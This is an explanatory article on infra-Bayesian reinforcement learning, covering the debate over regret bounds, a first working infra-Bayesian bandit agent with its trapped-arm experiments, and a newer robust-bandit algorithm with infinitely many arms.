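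This kind of protection requires a law that explains most of the good things that happen. Matolcsi describes an agent that has learned that the stove burns and expects everything it can't explain to go as badly as possible. When the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, none of its hypotheses explain this luck, so no regret bound guarantees any longer that it will avoid the stove.

One proposed repair is to add laws such as "the stove always burns, and everything else costs at most 2 a day on average". Matolcsi asks what period the average should cover. Any fixed period fails if good and bad days come in ever longer runs, like the heads and tails of the third coin. Averaging over the agent's whole life would mean allowing laws that refer to how long the agent will live, and classes that include such laws may not be learnable. For example, a stove might burn the agent for the first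 half of its life and turn things to gold after that, and the agent could find this out only by burning its hand for half its life.

In comments on the post, Kosoy first replied that an agent has to explore. Kosoy added that early chemists may also have looked foolish, but their experiments eventually produced fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that this agent had finished exploring the stove, and that good weather is an odd reason to lose the guarantee that it will stay away. Kosoy then agreed that a regret bound alone doesn't keep the agent off the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm such as UCB follows the best policy of some plausible hypothesis, so it should touch the stove only if that hypothesis makes doing so worthwhile.

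Kosoy also suggested a stronger requirement to rule out the behaviour, which was that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the environment. Kosoy soon withdrew the suggestion because two hypotheses can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both. Kosoy wrote that an agent with a rich enough prior might never be able to be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, and so would sometimes have to touch it.

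The later papers strengthen Kosoy's point about natural algorithms. IUCB takes only actions that are best under a hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, so a sunny day alone wouldn't send it to the stove. This protection comes from how IUCB works, not from its low regret, so Matolcsi is still right about what a regret bound can guarantee. If the evidence rules out every hypothesis, IUCB has no way to choose an action. The papers also give rates of learning, which Matolcsi's post mostly left out because they didn't affect its examples.

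Matolcsi's hardest question was whether any class of laws can be broad enough to cover the situations an agent will face and still small enough for the agent to use. Kosoy thinks such a class probably exists, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well in many domains. Matolcsi doubts that researchers will find it through theory. The 2024 and 2025 bounds don't answer the question because they apply only after someone has chosen a class, and the algorithm with the best bound may need too much computation to run.

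## A bandit with a hidden trap, and the first running infra-Bayesian agent

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent, a proof of concept that plays simple bandits and the Newcomb-like games from an earlier case. SPAR, a part-time, three-month programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors, supported their work. *Finding the Frame*, an RLC workshop on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning, accepted the paper.

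In each round the agent considers a short list of policies, some of which choose randomly between the arms. It computes the lower expectation of the reward under each policy, follows the policy with the highest one, and updates on the result. The problems have finitely many outcomes and no states, so the agent's actions in one round don't change what is possible in the next.

### What the program stores

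No program can list the infinitely many a-measures in an infradistribution, but if the convex set has finitely many corners, the program can store only those, because some corner always gives the lowest value. For one toss of a coin whose bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, it needs only the two ends, since a bias in between is never worse than both. The program also leaves out everything above the bottom of the set. The list doesn't grow as evidence arrives, because the update creates no new corners.

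Each corner is a distribution over entire histories, so it needs a compact description too. If an arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, the order of wins and losses doesn't matter, and two numbers summarize the history: N pulls and R wins. The program describes a corner by a list of success probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ that sum to one. The probability that the corner gives to a particular history is then

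Σ cᵢ pᵢ^R (1 − pᵢ)^(N−R).

Suppose a corner gives equal weight to success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the arm wins three times in four pulls. The likelihoods are in the ratio 0.0189 to 0.1029, so 0.7 now has about 84% of the weight, and the forecast for the next pull is 0.64. This is ordinary conditioning, which the program does by updating the counts, without revising the stored weights.

### Weighted and Knightian mixtures

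The program can combine hypotheses in two ways. A weighted mixture averages their values using prior probabilities, and a Knightian mixture puts them all in one set and takes the worst. If two hypotheses have lower expectations E₁ and E₂, and the first has prior probability w, a payoff f is worth

w E₁[f] + (1 − w) E₂[f] in the weighted mixture,
min( E₁[f], E₂[f] ) in the Knightian mixture.

If an arm's success probability is either 0.3 or 0.7, pulling it is worth 0.5 in an evenly weighted mixture and 0.3 in a Knightian one. Evidence changes the weights in the weighted mixture. The Knightian mixture has no prior weights, but the infra-Bayesian update still reduces the influence of hypotheses under which the evidence was unlikely.

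The choice also affects how much the program has to store. For ten hypotheses with two corners each, the Knightian mixture has at most 20 corners, because the program only joins the lists. The weighted mixture can have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because each of its corners combines one corner from every hypothesis. So far the program handles only small classes of hypotheses.

### Two arms with unknown odds

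The first bandit experiment checks the code. Aryal and colleagues gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure, a weighted mixture of many possible success probabilities, and gave a Bayesian agent the same hypotheses and prior. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst a-measure in its set, so with only one it should behave identically to the Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandits run with the same random seeds, the two agents' choices and regret were exactly the same.

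In the second experiment, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability in [0.3, 0.7], and the second with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism chooses new probabilities for both arms in each round. The arms have lower expectations of 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round.

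Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent certain of 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls the first arm. If the probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with someone who knows them. By the same measure, the infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, which happens when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

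This comparison is a weak test, because few people would give a Bayesian agent such a prior. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior over the allowed range also recommends the second arm, because it values the first arm at 0.5 and the second at 0.6. The maximin rule also doesn't minimize worst-case regret. An agent that pulled the second arm with probability 5/8 would have an average regret of at most about 0.19 a round, but it would guarantee an average reward of only about 0.36 a round, less than the maximin rule guarantees.

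The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first gave higher rewards for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because a hostile mechanism could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. But Kosoy and Pathak point out that with finitely many arms, an agent can protect itself against this while still learning, by using an ordinary adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3, a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the reward of the arm they pull.

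In the long run, Exp3's average reward per round is nearly as high as the better arm's. It would therefore average at least about 0.4 here, and close to 0.7 if the first arm kept returning 0.7, even without being given the intervals. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its guarantee holds from the first round, whereas Exp3 has to use some rounds to experiment.

### The trap

In the third experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a trap, with a penalty of 1,000 when it goes off. The published results are consistent with a 1% chance of the trap going off on each pull and with runs of 100 pulls.

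The trap then lowers the better-looking arm's average payoff from 0.7 to −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. In a safe world, the mistake is to pull the 0.3 arm, which yields 0.4 less on average. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against someone who knows everything about the world, and they counted these average differences instead of the actual losses. Every pull of the trapped arm therefore adds 9.6 to a run's regret, whether or not the trap goes off.

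The infra-Bayesian agent uses both kinds of mixture. It gives equal weight to the two possibilities for which arm is which, and treats "safe or risky" as Knightian. Once it knows which arm is which, its calculation is simple:

| | Safe world | Risky world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that pays more often | 0.7 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| Arm that pays less often | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent therefore looks for the arm that pays less often, so it counts a win against an arm. The Bayesian agents have the same hypotheses, but they assign a probability to the world being risky. Some are greedy and take the action with the highest expected reward, while the others use Thompson sampling, which means they act on a random draw from the posterior.

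| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior on risk | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
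| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 9.6, which corresponds to pulling the trapped arm once in 100 rounds. In an unlucky run, it took about fifteen pulls to recognize the arm. The greedy Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well. With a prior of 1% on risk, the greedy Bayesian kept pulling the trapped arm, typically until the trap went off. A 1% chance per pull gives a 63% chance of setting off the trap at least once in 100 pulls, which is close to the catastrophe rate in the experiment.

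When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99% of the time. Its median earnings were about 30, compared with about 70 for the greedy Bayesian. These medians don't reflect the rare risky worlds, where the greedy Bayesian's regret averages about 600. But only one world in a hundred is risky, so including them raises its average regret to about 7, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

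### A bad prior in a class that contains the truth

Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior "severely misspecified", but the Bayesian agent's hypothesis class was not misspecified, since it included every world in the experiment, safe or risky. The fault was a low prior on the truth, the mildest of the three faults described in the opening section.

A prior of 1% on the true kind of world limits the total loss in predictive accuracy to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That limit holds here, but it does little to protect the agent's reward, because a risky world looks almost exactly like a safe one until the trap goes off. The Bayesian agent predicts well for dozens of rounds, then loses 1,000 when it gets its first clear evidence of risk.

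A much less extreme prior would have been enough to prevent this. If a greedy Bayesian gives probability r to the world being risky and knows which arm pays more often, it values that arm at

0.7 − 10r,

and the other at 0.3. It avoids the better-looking arm whenever r is above 0.04. A Bayesian with an even prior on safe and risky, or any prior comfortably above 4%, would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent in both settings, with the same low regret in risky worlds and the same needless caution in safe ones.

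So with the Knightian mixture the designer doesn't have to choose r, but in this problem the effect is much the same as setting r above 4%. If the designer softens the pessimism with a prior, there is again a number to choose. An agent that gave weight w to "safe or risky, no telling which" and the rest to "safe" would avoid the better-looking arm when w was above 4%.

The experiment is still relevant to rare disasters, where a designer may have no data to estimate r and might well guess 1%. Each mistaken pull loses 24 times as much in a risky world as in a safe one, so a designer who can't estimate the risk has good reason to be cautious. A designer who knows that only 1% of worlds are risky would waste that information by treating the risk as Knightian.

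A cautious agent that avoids the better-looking arm also never learns whether that arm has a trap, so in a safe world it would miss out on about 40 units of reward over 100 rounds and 400 over 1,000. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, which allows regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Kosoy instead measures regret against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If the hypothesis allows the world to be either safe or risky, that guarantee is only 0.3 a round, which the cautious agent gets. It therefore has almost no regret by this measure, however much it could have earned from the other arm.

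### Testing an agent whose class leaves out the truth

A direct test of nonrealizability needs an environment that matches none of the Bayesian's hypotheses. Dai and colleagues describe a firm that can settle permanently on the worse of two prices. That firm would be a simple start, because both of its hypotheses are false.

Putting the two hypotheses into a Knightian mixture wouldn't make the class correct, because no average of them gives the true earnings, which are 1 a day at the low price and 2 a day at the high price. The infra-Bayesian agent would need a hypothesis that is incomplete but true, such as "the low price earns between 0.5 and 1.5, and the high price earns between 1.5 and 2.5". It would also need false alternatives to that hypothesis, so that it had something to learn.

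The comparison also has to be fair. If the infra-Bayesian agent gets a true law and the Bayesian agent gets only false hypotheses, the designer has decided the result in advance. The Bayesian agent should therefore have a reasonable prior over the distributions that each law allows.

A harder test would use the robust bandits that Kosoy and Pathak study. As in the traffic light case, an adversary can pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. If the adversary keeps changing its choice in response to the learner, a Bayesian whose hypotheses all have fixed probabilities has no true hypothesis in its class. An infra-Bayesian learner has one, but must find out which of its hypotheses is true.

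The test should also include Exp3. Exp3 would probably do well with two arms, so there should be far more arms than a learner could try one by one. In some runs, the environment should occasionally break the true law, because real laws of this kind will often be slightly wrong, and the theorems for incomplete models and robust bandits don't cover that case.

### Faster algorithms for robust bandits

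Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large hypothesis classes and function approximation (for instance, with neural networks) as open problems. They say some further work is under way, aimed mainly at decisions over several steps.

The newest related result is theoretical and doesn't build on their program. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak, who see bandits as a step toward more complex problems, found an algorithm for a class of robust bandits with infinitely many arms. Over T rounds, its regret grows like √T, ignoring logarithms, and its running time grows only polynomially with T and the size of the problem. This removes one of the obstacles left by the traffic light case, where the learner could use unlimited computation.

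In this class, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps a record of the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen, in the form of an ellipsoid V that grows as it learns. It gives each arm x the score

min over outcomes y of [ reward(x, y) + λ p_V(x, y) ],

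where p_V(x, y) is small for combinations like those already seen and large for unfamiliar ones. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score. A bad outcome lowers an arm's score only if the learner has seen something like it, so the learner is optimistic about anything unfamiliar. It repeats the arm until the average outcome departs clearly enough from its record, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only like the logarithm of T.

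An earlier version repeated each arm for a fixed number of rounds, which gave regret of order T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak write that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T.

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a total of 1 among several quantities. Finding the best arm is then hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. The paper has no experiments and leaves open whether its techniques extend to environments with states.
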